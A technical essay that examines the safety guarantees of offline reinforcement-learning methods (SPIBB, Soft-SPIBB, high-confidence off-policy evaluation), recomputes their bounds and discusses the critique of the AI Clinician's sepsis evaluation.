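Other authors had relied on the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe before it was corrected. Scholl and colleagues name two works from 2020 that repeat it. One is a paper on estimated baselines by Simão and colleagues, two of whose three authors had also co-written the Soft-SPIBB paper. The other is Leurent's doctoral thesis at the University of Lille, on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Neither could have cited the correction, since Scholl submitted his thesis in April 2021 and the conference paper followed in January 2022. The correction has drawn few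 citations. The Technical University of Munich's undated entry for *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* lists four in the Scopus database.

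## SPIBB: the sample threshold in the theorem and in the experiments

SPIBB, the predecessor of Soft-SPIBB, has a better reputation, and Scholl and colleagues class it as provably safe. Its theorem depends on a single sample threshold. If the data contain fewer samples of an action in a given state than this threshold, the algorithm must keep the baseline policy's probability for that action. For one benchmark with 25 states, the threshold has to be about two million for the guarantee to be useful. The published experiments on finite problems set it between 5 and 100.

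### Copying the baseline where data are thin

The theorem covers the version of SPIBB that Laroche and colleagues call Π_b-SPIBB. It treats a state-action pair as rare if the pair appears in the log at most N∧ times, and it gives each rare action the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the non-rare action with the highest estimated value. The program then recomputes the action values in the estimated model and repeats this step until nothing changes. The result is the best policy in the estimated model among all policies that copy the baseline on rare pairs.

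An example in the paper's appendix has four actions with estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which the baseline takes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and fourth actions are rare in the log, so the new policy keeps them at 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.7 to the third. The fourth action has a higher estimated value than the third, but the log has too little data on it to justify raising its probability.

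According to the theorem, with probability at least 1−δ the learned policy π_D falls short of the baseline by at most

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √( (2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ Ĵ(π_D) − Ĵ(π_b) ].

The bracketed term is the improvement in the estimated model. It is never negative because the baseline is one of the permitted policies. The first term is therefore the worst case, and a user can compute it before seeing any data.

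Every policy, including the baseline, passes through rare pairs, whose estimates are poor. In their proof, Laroche and colleagues therefore describe the process in larger steps. Each step begins with a well-sampled action and then follows the baseline through any rare actions until the policy can choose freely again. The new policy and the baseline differ only in these free choices, so both are policies in the larger-step process. Because the baseline produced the log, the log also records where the larger step ended after each use of a well-sampled action. Every action the policy can freely choose therefore has more than N∧ recorded outcomes.

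Weissman's inequality then limits the error of each outcome distribution to ε, the square root in the formula. An error of ε changes the value of a policy by at most 2εV_max/(1−γ), and comparing two policies doubles that, which gives the factor of 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the bound for a single policy could be halved to εV_max/(1−γ), but they have not proved it. A proof would cut the required threshold to a quarter of its current value.

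### Two relatives without a theorem

The variant Π≤b-SPIBB lets the new policy lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In the four-action example, it drops the first action and gives the third 0.8. Laroche and colleagues state that this version loses the guarantee. Suppose a baseline chooses evenly between an action that always pays 0.5 and one that pays 10 with probability 0.1. The log contains 11 uses of the first and 9 of the second, and the threshold is 10. The probability that none of the nine uses paid anything is 0.39. In that case, Π≤b-SPIBB drops the second action and the average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5, while Π_b-SPIBB keeps the baseline's even split.

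In most experiments, Π_≤b-SPIBB was nevertheless the safer of the two. The paper's explanation is that a baseline tends to take better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often bad and dropping them usually helps. When the data came from a uniformly random policy instead, Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better. The strong results for Π_≤b-SPIBB therefore depend partly on the baselines used in the benchmarks.

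SPIBB-DQN extends the idea to continuous states, using a neural network to estimate the action values. Hardly any state occurs twice, so it replaces the count with a pseudo-count. In the version Laroche and colleagues tested, each recorded use of the same action in a state at distance d from the current one adds max(0, 1−d) to the pseudo-count. They ran it on a simulated helicopter with nine actions and logs of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8.

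The theorem does not cover this program. A concentration inequality requires repeated samples from one distribution, but a pseudo-count of 8 may come from 80 transitions at distance 0.9, each from a different state with its own distribution. Pseudo-counts also depend on the units, since doubling the scale of every coordinate doubles all the distances and lowers the pseudo-counts. The paper proves that the training targets of SPIBB-DQN lead to the same action values as Π_b-SPIBB, but only for finite problems with real counts.

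### The bound at the settings people used

Scholl and colleagues ran Π_b-SPIBB on Wet Chicken, the river benchmark with 25 states and 5 actions, at γ = 0.95. A search for the best performance selected N∧ = 7. They do not print the loss that the theorem allows at this setting, but it is easy to compute. With their V_max of 20 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.85, and the first term of the bound is

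(4 × 20 / 0.05) × √(2 × 25.85 / 7) = 1,600 × 2.72 ≈ 4,350.

Returns on this benchmark lie between 0 and 80. The baseline in this experiment had a return of 29.8, so no policy can fall more than 29.8 below it, and the bound rules out no possible loss until N∧ reaches about 149,000. At N∧ = 7, even the first step of the proof gives no information, because it bounds an L1 distance by 2.72 when that distance can never exceed 2.

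The original experiments have the same problem. One uses a grid of 25 cells with four actions and a reward of 1 at the goal, where the baseline is worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 to 100, and even at 100 the formula allows a loss of 57. On their random MDPs, with 50 states and N∧ = 10, it allows a loss of 236, although no policy there can be worth more than 1. When the worst 1% of runs on these MDPs fell below a strong baseline, Laroche and colleagues wrote that the theory predicts this loss, because the theorem guarantees only approximate safety. But the theory does not predict the loss, since a limit of 236 allows any possible result.

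They also remark that the earlier theorem of Petrik and colleagues would have given only a trivial bound in all their experiments. The comparison is fair insofar as the earlier bound depends on the least-visited pair in the log, which nobody can choose, whereas a user of SPIBB can raise N∧ until the bound is nontrivial. But none of the experiments raised it that far. *More for Less* reports that the threshold in the theorem is often too large to be practical, so people commonly tune N∧ instead.

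The remaining evidence is experimental, and it is good for small simulated problems. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiments on finite problems 100,000 times. On the grid, with data collected by the baseline, Π_b-SPIBB was slightly unsafe only when the threshold was low and the log contained ten trajectories.

### Recomputing the printed threshold

How large would N∧ have to be? Solving the first term of the bound for the threshold gives

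N∧ = 32 V_max² ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) / (ζ²(1−γ)²).

Scholl and colleagues wanted an allowed loss of 8 on Wet Chicken, as for their own algorithm, and print a threshold of 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05. Inserting the numbers gives something else:

32 × 400 × 25.846 / (64 × 0.0025) ≈ 2,067,670.

The correct formula gives the printed figure when δ = 0.95, so someone probably entered the confidence level instead of the failure probability. The formula in the paper also lacks the square on V_max. As written, it gives a threshold of about 103,400, at which the theorem allows a loss of 36 instead of 8. The printed figure must therefore come from the correct formula with the wrong δ.

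Neither slip affects their conclusion. They left Π_b-SPIBB out of their test of the bounds because it would return the baseline unless the log had far more than ten million steps. The correct threshold is 13% higher, which strengthens the case for leaving it out.

It is still worth recomputing such constants, because errors in them differ widely in their effects. The failure probability appears inside a logarithm, so even confusing 0.05 with 0.95 changes little. V_max appears squared. Scholl and colleagues take it as a limit on the value of a policy, which is an average over runs, while Laroche and colleagues define it as a limit on the return. Returns between 0 and 80 have a limit of 40 after centring, and with that number the threshold is 8.27 million. (The proof in the SPIBB paper has a slip too. Its last line drops a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which would lower the threshold by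 3%.)

### When the count depends on the outcomes

All these figures assume that Weissman's inequality applies with n equal to the count in the log. But in a log of trajectories, the count depends partly on the outcomes.

Suppose, as in the earlier trap example, that an action returns to the same state with probability ½ and otherwise ends the run. A log of one run with ten visits contains nine returns and one ending, so the observed frequency of returning is 0.9, an error of 0.4. Hoeffding's inequality for m independent samples, as stated in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022), limits the probability of an error of at least ε to 2exp(−2mε²). For m = 10 and ε = 0.4 this limit is about 0.08, but every one-run log with ten visits has an error of 0.4.

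The guarantee can still hold because δ applies to all logs together. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for N visits is √(ln 40/(2N)), and the error in this example is ½ − 1/N. The error exceeds the margin only when N is at least 12, and a run reaches 12 visits with probability 1/2,048, well below 0.05.

SPIBB's threshold makes the effect easy to overlook. With N∧ = 7, the program trusts the action only after eight or more visits, and in every such log the estimated probability of returning is at least 0.875. Whenever the program acts on this estimate, the estimate is badly wrong. But that happens in only one log in 128. In the others, the program copies the baseline and does no harm. (With many runs in the log, the bias shrinks.)

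The argument fails when someone decides how much data to collect by looking at the results. Suppose a hospital reruns the algorithm every month and stops as soon as the new policy looks clearly better than current practice. The number of samples then depends on the estimate. For a fair coin, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability 1, the observed frequency will eventually differ from 1/2 by more than Hoeffding's margin. This may take very long, but a fixed-sample inequality doesn't limit how long the analyst can wait. An analyst who stops at that moment has a false bound, whatever the value of δ.

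There are several repairs:

- A union bound over sample sizes is the simplest. It treats the outcomes of each action as a sequence drawn beforehand. If the averages of the first n outcomes are accurate for every n up to a maximum T, then the estimate is accurate whatever the count turns out to be. This adds ln T to the logarithm. For Wet Chicken and a log of ten million steps, the threshold rises by 62%, to 3.36 million. The repair also covers early stopping, provided that T was fixed beforehand.
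- Martingale inequalities allow each sample to depend on earlier ones. A martingale is a running total whose next change is zero on average, given everything so far. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) rejects Weissman's inequality for data from trajectories and uses Azuma's inequality for martingales instead. Azuma's inequality still needs a fixed number of steps. Taking the length T of the whole log as that number is valid, but it widens the margin by a factor of √(T/N), which is 10 for an action with 100 uses in 10,000 steps. Finer martingale inequalities avoid most of this loss.
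- The subsampling method in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* restores near-independence at the price of some data. It needs separate trajectories, so it does not help with Wet Chicken, where each log is a single long one.

### How the SPIBB proof treats the counts

The SPIBB paper uses none of these repairs. Its Proposition 1 puts the observed count into the fixed-sample inequality. It cites Petrik and colleagues for the proof, but they assume that the number of samples at each state-action pair is fixed in advance.

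The larger steps in the proof create two more gaps. The counts in the log determine which actions are rare, and therefore what the larger steps are, but the inequality requires the steps to be fixed before anyone sees the log. A crude repair is a union bound over all 2^125 possible sets of rare pairs in Wet Chicken, which would raise the threshold from 2.07 million to about 9 million.

The other gap resembles the faulty step in Soft-SPIBB. Weissman's inequality applies to the observed frequencies with which the larger steps ended in each state, but the program calculates the probability of each end state by chaining single transitions from the estimated model, including those at rare pairs. The proof treats the two as the same. They should usually be close in a log of complete trajectories under the baseline, because a pair that is rare in the log normally has little weight in the larger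 steps, but the proof doesn't bound the difference. A footnote does require the baseline to have generated the trajectories, which rules out the kind of lopsided dataset that refutes Soft-SPIBB's error bound.

Laroche and colleagues describe their bounds as Bayesian, but that does not close the gaps in the proof. In a Bayesian analysis, the rule for stopping data collection usually makes no difference. The proof, however, uses Weissman's inequality, which involves no prior and limits the probability of a misleading log in a given environment.

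These gaps do not show that the theorem is false. It is probably true with a somewhat larger threshold, and the constants have slack elsewhere. The gaps don't matter to someone choosing N∧ = 7, because the bound is vacuous there whether or not they are fixed.

### What a tighter analysis gains

Most of the threshold comes from the term 2^|S|, which contributes 17.3 of the 25.8 in the logarithm for Wet Chicken. *More for Less* removes this term by splitting each transition into steps with two possible outcomes. If an action can lead to k states, the process goes either to the first of them or to an auxiliary state. From there it goes either to the second or to another auxiliary state, and so on until only two of the k states are left. Because each step has two possible outcomes, 2² replaces 2^|S|. This increases the number of state-action pairs, up to |S|²|A|, but that number appears only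 inside the logarithm. The transformation is used only in the proof, and the program stays the same.

According to the paper, the number of samples needed at each pair then grows logarithmically with the number of states, whereas in the original bound it grows linearly. Putting 3,125 pairs with two successors each into SPIBB's formula lowers the threshold for Wet Chicken from 2.07 million to about 1.05 million. With 4 actions, the threshold falls by a factor of 3 for 50 states and by a factor of 35 for 1,000 states. A second method in the paper replaces Weissman's inequality with one based on the incomplete beta function, which suits cases with two outcomes.

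These numbers are reliable only if the proof handles discounting correctly. The transformation applies no discount in auxiliary states, because a discount there would change the policies' values. With 25 possible successors, one real step can become 24 steps, each with its own estimation error. SPIBB's proof gets its factor 1/(1−γ) from a discount factor of at most γ at every step. The auxiliary states have a discount factor of 1, so the bound does not automatically carry over. Merging the auxiliary steps back into one would restore the discount, but it would also restore the many successors and the 2^|S|. A proof of the smaller threshold therefore needs a separate argument for the undiscounted steps.

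Most users still can't collect a million visits to a single state-action pair, so the improvement matters more for large problems than for this one.

### When nobody knows the baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it needs to know them. In a hospital, the log shows what the doctors did but not the probabilities with which they chose. Simão and colleagues replace π_b(a|s) with the observed frequency N(s,a)/N(s), and use equal probabilities in states that the log does not contain. For any algorithm with a guarantee (ζ, δ) for a known baseline, their theorem gives one for the estimated baseline, with failure probability δ + 2δ′ and allowed loss

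ζ + (2R_max/(1−γ)) √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of trajectories. For the random MDPs with 50 states and 4 actions, and δ′ = 0.01, the extra term is 15.7 at 2,000 trajectories, the largest log that Laroche and colleagues used on this benchmark. It falls below 1, the most any policy can be worth there, only at about 495,000 trajectories.

Part of the proof shows how to avoid random counts. It bounds the error in how often each pair appears in the log by treating whole trajectories as the samples. The trajectories are independent and their number is fixed, so the inequality applies directly.

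Two other steps rest on informal arguments. The first applies the original guarantee to the estimated baseline as if that policy had produced the log. The argument is that the estimated baseline makes the observed data more likely than the true baseline does. That is true of any maximum-likelihood estimate, but the log is still not a random sample from the estimated policy. Its action frequencies match the policy's probabilities exactly, whereas those in a random sample would vary around them. SPIBB's proof requires that the baseline being copied generated the trajectories.

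The second step compares the visits that the estimated baseline would make in the true environment with those in the log. The authors argue that the two must be closer than if they were independent, because both depend on the same data, and so they use the bound for independent data. This is plausible, but they do not prove it.

In their experiments, Simão and colleagues found that SPIBB performed almost as well without the true baseline as with it. Laroche and colleagues deliberately broke the same condition by using data from a uniformly random policy and giving SPIBB a different baseline to copy. SPIBB still clearly outperformed its competitors, and it was completely safe except when the threshold was 10 or less and the log had 20 trajectories or fewer.

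## High-confidence off-policy evaluation: approximate tests and reused data

SPIBB and its relatives restrict what the program may learn. High-confidence off-policy evaluation instead lets any program propose a policy and then tests that policy on recorded data before anyone uses it, so the proof only has to cover the test. "Off-policy" means that the data come from a different policy than the one being tested. The method needs no estimated model and no minimum count for each state-action pair. However, the exact version needs far more data than most users have, and the approximate versions people use instead can certify a harmful policy.

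### Reweighting old data

Suppose the operator from the first section, who runs the machine fast 5% of the time, is considering a policy that runs it fast half the time. The new policy would make each recorded fast decision ten times as often, so that decision gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. A slow decision gets 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. The importance weight of a whole trajectory is the product over its T steps:

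w = ∏_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

Three fast decisions in a row have a weight of 1,000. Multiplying a trajectory's return by its weight, w, gives its importance-weighted return, and the average of these over many trajectories approaches the new policy's value.

This works because the probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so w is the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the baseline. Multiplying each weighted return by the trajectory's baseline probability and summing over all trajectories therefore gives the new policy's expected return, with no need to estimate the transition probabilities.

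The samples are whole trajectories, so their number doesn't depend on outcomes unless someone stops collecting data early. The states don't have to be Markov. But the method requires two conditions that are doubtful in a hospital: the analyst must know the baseline's action probabilities, and the baseline's choices must have depended only on what the log records.

### Why exact bounds are rarely usable

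Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turn these weighted returns into a lower bound on the new policy's value. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If no weighted return can exceed b, Hoeffding's inequality in its one-sided form gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

J(π) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where X̄ is the average of the n weighted returns.

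The problem is that b can be very large. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new policy always takes the first. A trajectory's weight doubles with every match, so b is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. With 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 12,800, for a value that lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 165 trillion trajectories. The inequality is loose, but the data are also nearly useless here, because there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 trajectories follows the new policy throughout, in which case every weight is zero.

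When the two policies are more alike, a better inequality helps. Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted return above a threshold c by c. Since weighted returns are never negative, this can only lower their expected value, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true value. With Y_i = min(X_i, c) and s² the sample variance of the Y_i, their bound is

J(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ).

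The bound no longer depends on the largest possible importance weight. The threshold c must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so a twentieth of the trajectories are used to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

They compared the inequalities on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. From 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. The inequality of Maurer and Pontil gave −129,703, and the truncated version gave 0.154. (Both negative figures imply a largest possible weighted return of 1.5 billion, while the text gives 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The slip doesn't affect the comparison.)

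The second experiment chose advertisements in a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. The baseline earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new policy 0.086. It took two million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Collecting that many trajectories is feasible for a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day but not for a hospital.

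Later comparisons gave similar results. In *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), the truncated bound stayed close to zero at every sample size tested, and the paper notes that a tight bound may require ten million trajectories. The paper's own method gave much tighter bounds. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also reports tighter bounds, but they depend on realizability.

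### A test on held-out data

In their second paper of 2015, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh build an algorithm around such a bound. It sets aside four fifths of the trajectories as a test set and uses the remaining fifth to search for one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test. It then uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound meets the user's chosen minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user would normally keep the baseline.

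The search can use any method, even an unreliable one, because the guarantee comes entirely from the test. In the experiments, the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and δ does not account for error in that estimate.

In 2019, Thomas and others generalised the scheme to other kinds of machine learning under the name "Seldonian". The user supplies a function g that is positive when a result is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy Pr[ g(result) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1−δ. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes their demonstration as a simulated diabetes treatment that had to avoid dangerously low blood sugar. An earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), classes the advertising algorithms as "Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian".

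The framework defines "No Solution Found" as safe, which is reasonable if the goal is to do no worse than the baseline. But if the goal is to keep cost under a limit, returning no solution may leave in place a practice that already exceeds it, as the operator's habit did with a limit of 0.3. For models that would fail such a test, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead proposes rejecting some of the model's outputs until the risk is acceptable. This method controls only the expected risk, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds with probability 1−δ.

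### What the substitutes give up

Because the exact bound needs so much data, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also offers two approximate ones. The first is Student's t-test, with the lower bound

X̄ − t s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. It would be exact if the sample average were normally distributed, which is nearly true for large enough n. The other is the bootstrap. The program draws 2,000 new samples from the observed weighted returns, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the bound, with corrections for bias and skewness.

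On mountain car, the exact bound needed 900 trajectories to certify an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. However, both substitutes estimate uncertainty only from values in the log. A huge weighted return that is possible but has not yet occurred affects b in Hoeffding's inequality, but not s or any bootstrap sample.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses these approximate bounds "semi-safe", meaning that it would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true. To show that the assumption is reasonable, they tested the bounds on samples from a gamma distribution, which they say has a heavy upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5%, the bootstrap's was about 5%, and the exact bound made no errors in 100,000 trials.

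But this gamma distribution is a mild test, because the largest of 100,000 draws from it is typically about seven times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was 1,650 times the mean. The error rates in the reinforcement-learning experiments were also low: zero for two problems and below 0.6% for mountain car. However, the zero for advertising comes from only ten runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

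A third substitute changes the estimate itself. Weighted importance sampling, or self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

Σ_i w_i R_i / Σ_i w_i

The result is much less variable and always lies between the smallest and largest observed return, so it cannot be an absurd value like −5,831,000. However, it is a ratio, not an average of independent unbiased samples, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, whatever the new policy is. With thousands of trajectories, two or three may have nearly all the weight, so the estimate is roughly their average return. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses this estimate only to choose the candidate, where an error cannot make the test unsafe.

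*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment. The method needs far less data than importance sampling alone, but its bounds are approximate, and errors in the model can affect them.

### A harmful action that the log does not contain

The approximate tests fail most clearly when they are used to bound a cost. Suppose each run has one step, and the baseline takes a harmful action with probability 0.001 while the new policy takes it with probability 0.5. The harmful action has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, so the new policy's true expected cost is 0.5.

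In a log of 1,000 runs, the harmful action is absent with probability 0.999^1000, or 0.37. Every weighted cost is then zero, so the average and standard deviation are zero, and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. The bootstrap gives the same bound because every resample also consists of zeros, and the self-normalised estimate is zero too. At δ = 0.05 the test should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but it wrongly certifies the policy as harmless in 37% of logs.

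Tripling the data doesn't solve the problem. With 3,000 runs, the harmful action is absent from only 5% of logs, but the t-test's upper bound is also too low when the action occurs just once, so the test fails in 20% of logs. With 10,000 runs, it still fails in about 7%. Hoeffding's inequality remains correct at all these sample sizes. Its b is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so for 1,000 runs without the harmful action, its upper bound on the cost is 19.4, which is too high to be useful.

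The same gap in the data would not invalidate a lower bound on reward if returns are never negative, as Thomas and colleagues prove in an appendix. Trajectories that the baseline cannot produce contribute nothing to the weighted average, as if their return were zero. Since their true return is at least zero, the expected estimate is at or below the true value. When estimating cost, the missing trajectories also count as zero, but zero is the lowest possible cost, so the policy can look safer than it is. Truncation has the same problem, because cutting off large weighted costs lowers the estimate.

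An analyst can avoid the problem by computing a lower bound on 1 minus the cost. In the example, this payoff is 1 for harmless actions and 0 for the harmful one. Each harmless run has a weight of 0.5/0.999, or 0.5005, which is also the largest possible weighted payoff. For the log without the harmful action, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.481, so the cost is at most 0.519. This bound is valid and close to the true cost, and it uses the same 1,000 runs. It works because the action with the enormous weight now has a payoff of zero. In longer problems, the weights of harmless trajectories can also become large, which will make the bound loose again, but missing data will still count against the policy. The t-test can still give an invalid bound. All the weighted payoffs in this log are equal, so its lower bound is 0.5005, very slightly above the true value of 0.5.

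### Testing more than once

A valid test at δ = 0.05 passes an unsafe policy up to 5% of the time. If someone tests 20 unsafe candidates on independent data, the probability that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* notes that testing two candidates can raise the error rate to 2δ, so its algorithm tests only one.

An analyst who wants to test 20 candidates on the same data can use the union bound and run each test at δ/20 = 0.0025. This widens the t-test's margin by 71% and Hoeffding's by 41%. The correction still works if the analyst thinks of the candidates one at a time, as long as the maximum number is fixed and the analyst learns only that each failed test failed, because the next candidate after a run of failures is then the same whatever the test data contain. But an analyst who sees the computed bounds and adjusts the next candidate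 to raise them is training on the test set, and dividing δ by 20 does not correct for that.

Thomas and colleagues face this problem in Daedalus, a version of their algorithm that repeatedly collects data, tests a candidate and switches to it if it passes. Daedalus discards the test data after each switch. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps them, even though the old test results influenced which policy collected the later data and thus which candidate comes next. The theory covers Daedalus, but Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 and use it in the repeated experiments. They argue that the influence is small and that the exact bound is conservative enough to more than offset the error. That is plausible for the exact bound, but the bootstrap has no such safety margin, since its error rate in the gamma test was already about 5%.

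The paper also wrongly stated that the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy in k rounds of testing is at most 2δ. The first author corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017), after a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, noticed the error. For 20 rounds at δ = 0.05, the printed bound is 10% and the correct one is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that the sharper formula 1 − (1−δ)^k, which gives 64%, remains unproven here because the rounds share training data.

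### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical use of these methods is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are uncertain. The program learned a policy from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. It sorted patients into 750 states and treatments into 25 dose combinations, with one decision every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

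The authors built 500 models, each from a different random 80% of the Boston data. They evaluated each model's policy on the remaining 20% with self-normalised weights and a bootstrap, and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. According to the paper, this bound exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy "provided that enough models were built", and the selection method maximises "the theoretical statistical safety" of the result.

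The highest of 500 lower bounds is not a 95% lower bound. If all 500 policies were equally good and their estimates were independent and normally distributed, the highest bound would on average be 1.4 standard errors above the true value. The actual estimates shared patients, so the excess was probably smaller, but one would expect a need for "enough models" if selection had raised the bound.

The selected policy was, however, also tested on a second database, with 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. This is the right remedy for selection among the 500 models, which cannot explain the result there. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Since survival is worth 100 and death −100, a value of 84.5 means a mortality of at most 7.75%, and less with discounting. Hospital mortality in this database was 16.4%, so the estimate implies that different doses of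 two standard treatments would prevent more than half of the deaths. The paper notes that new treatments in this field had failed for 10 to 15 years. An effect this large is more likely to be an error in the evaluation than a real benefit.

One weakness is that the estimate depends mostly on a few patients. The AI policy recommends a single action in each state, so a trajectory would have a weight of zero as soon as the doctor did anything else. The evaluation therefore used a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement reduces a trajectory's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal, so most of the weight goes to patients whose doctors almost always agreed with the policy. Doctors in the second database gave the suggested dose of fluids about 36% of the time. If agreement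 were independent from one step to the next, fewer than one patient in a million would have 14 agreements in a row. Agreement certainly comes in streaks, so the real number is higher, but patients with such streaks are unlikely to be typical.

The comparison also depended on how the authors estimated the doctors' probabilities. They repeated it with 500 versions of the doctors' policy and one fixed AI policy, and the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of cases.

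### The policy that gives no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in one of the original paper's figures, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Withholding all treatment from septic patients is surely worse than what doctors do, so the evaluation method gave the wrong answer in a case where the right one is known.

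Suppose one of the 750 states contains mild and severe cases in equal numbers, because the recorded variables don't separate them. Without treatment, mortality is 10% for mild cases and 60% for severe ones. Treatment lowers mortality for severe cases to 50%. The doctors treat all the severe cases and none of the mild ones, so overall mortality is 30%. To evaluate a policy of no treatment, importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2, so that they represent everyone in the state. But the untreated patients are all mild cases, so the estimated mortality is 10%, when the true figure is 35%. More data will not correct this error, and no confidence bound accounts for it, because the doctors' choices depended on severity, which the state doesn't record.

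Jeter and colleagues describe the bias somewhat differently. They argue that the weighting ignores patients whom the program would have treated differently from the doctors, so the program can learn to avoid hard cases. But the published method finds each policy in the estimated model and applies importance weights only afterwards. Avoiding hard cases could therefore give a policy an advantage only when the method chooses among the 500 models.

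They also built their own version, which recommended no treatment for hours while one patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. This is weaker evidence because their version used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and made decisions every hour instead of every four hours.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the original authors agreed that the weighting evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy benefits in the same way. They argued that if it did, the program would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This argument fails because the recommendations come from the estimated model, while the bias is in the evaluation. A policy that recommends many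 drugs can also get an inflated score if the patients who happened to receive those doses were healthier than others in the same state.

The reply also reports that mortality among simulated patients in the estimated model was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match does not show that the model predicts outcomes under the AI policy. Komorowski and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 papers for the view that the bootstrap is safe enough for high-risk uses such as healthcare. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* notes that medical researchers often use the bootstrap, but it classes the method as semi-safe and applies it to the average weighted return of a single candidate, not to the best of 500 self-normalised estimates.

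The two sides are closer on the practical question than their tone suggests. The reply says that the AI Clinician is "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and needs trials with real patients, as the original paper also said. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* supports this caution. It tested a different sepsis treatment algorithm, based on neural networks, and found that the learned policy could change considerably with the input variables, time step, reward and random seed.

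### Corrupted records

The failure probability δ accounts for unlucky samples but not for false entries in the log, and importance weighting can let a few false entries determine the bound. In the example with 20 steps and a weight ratio of 2, a single forged trajectory with a return of 1 and the largest possible weight adds 105 to the average of 10,000 weighted returns. One such entry does not raise the t-test's lower bound, because it also increases the standard deviation, which pushes the bound below zero. Three such entries, however, produce a lower bound of about 16 for a value that cannot exceed 1. A careful forger could make the bound believable by using trajectories with smaller weights.

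Truncation limits how much each forged trajectory can raise the estimate. In the mountain-car data, where the best threshold was about 100, one forgery can add only about 0.001 to the average, so raising it by 0.1 takes around a hundred. If the estimate is of a cost, an attacker can make the policy look safe just by deleting entries. In the example with the harmful action, a log of 10,000 runs contains about ten harmful entries, and a t-test on the log without them certifies a cost of zero.

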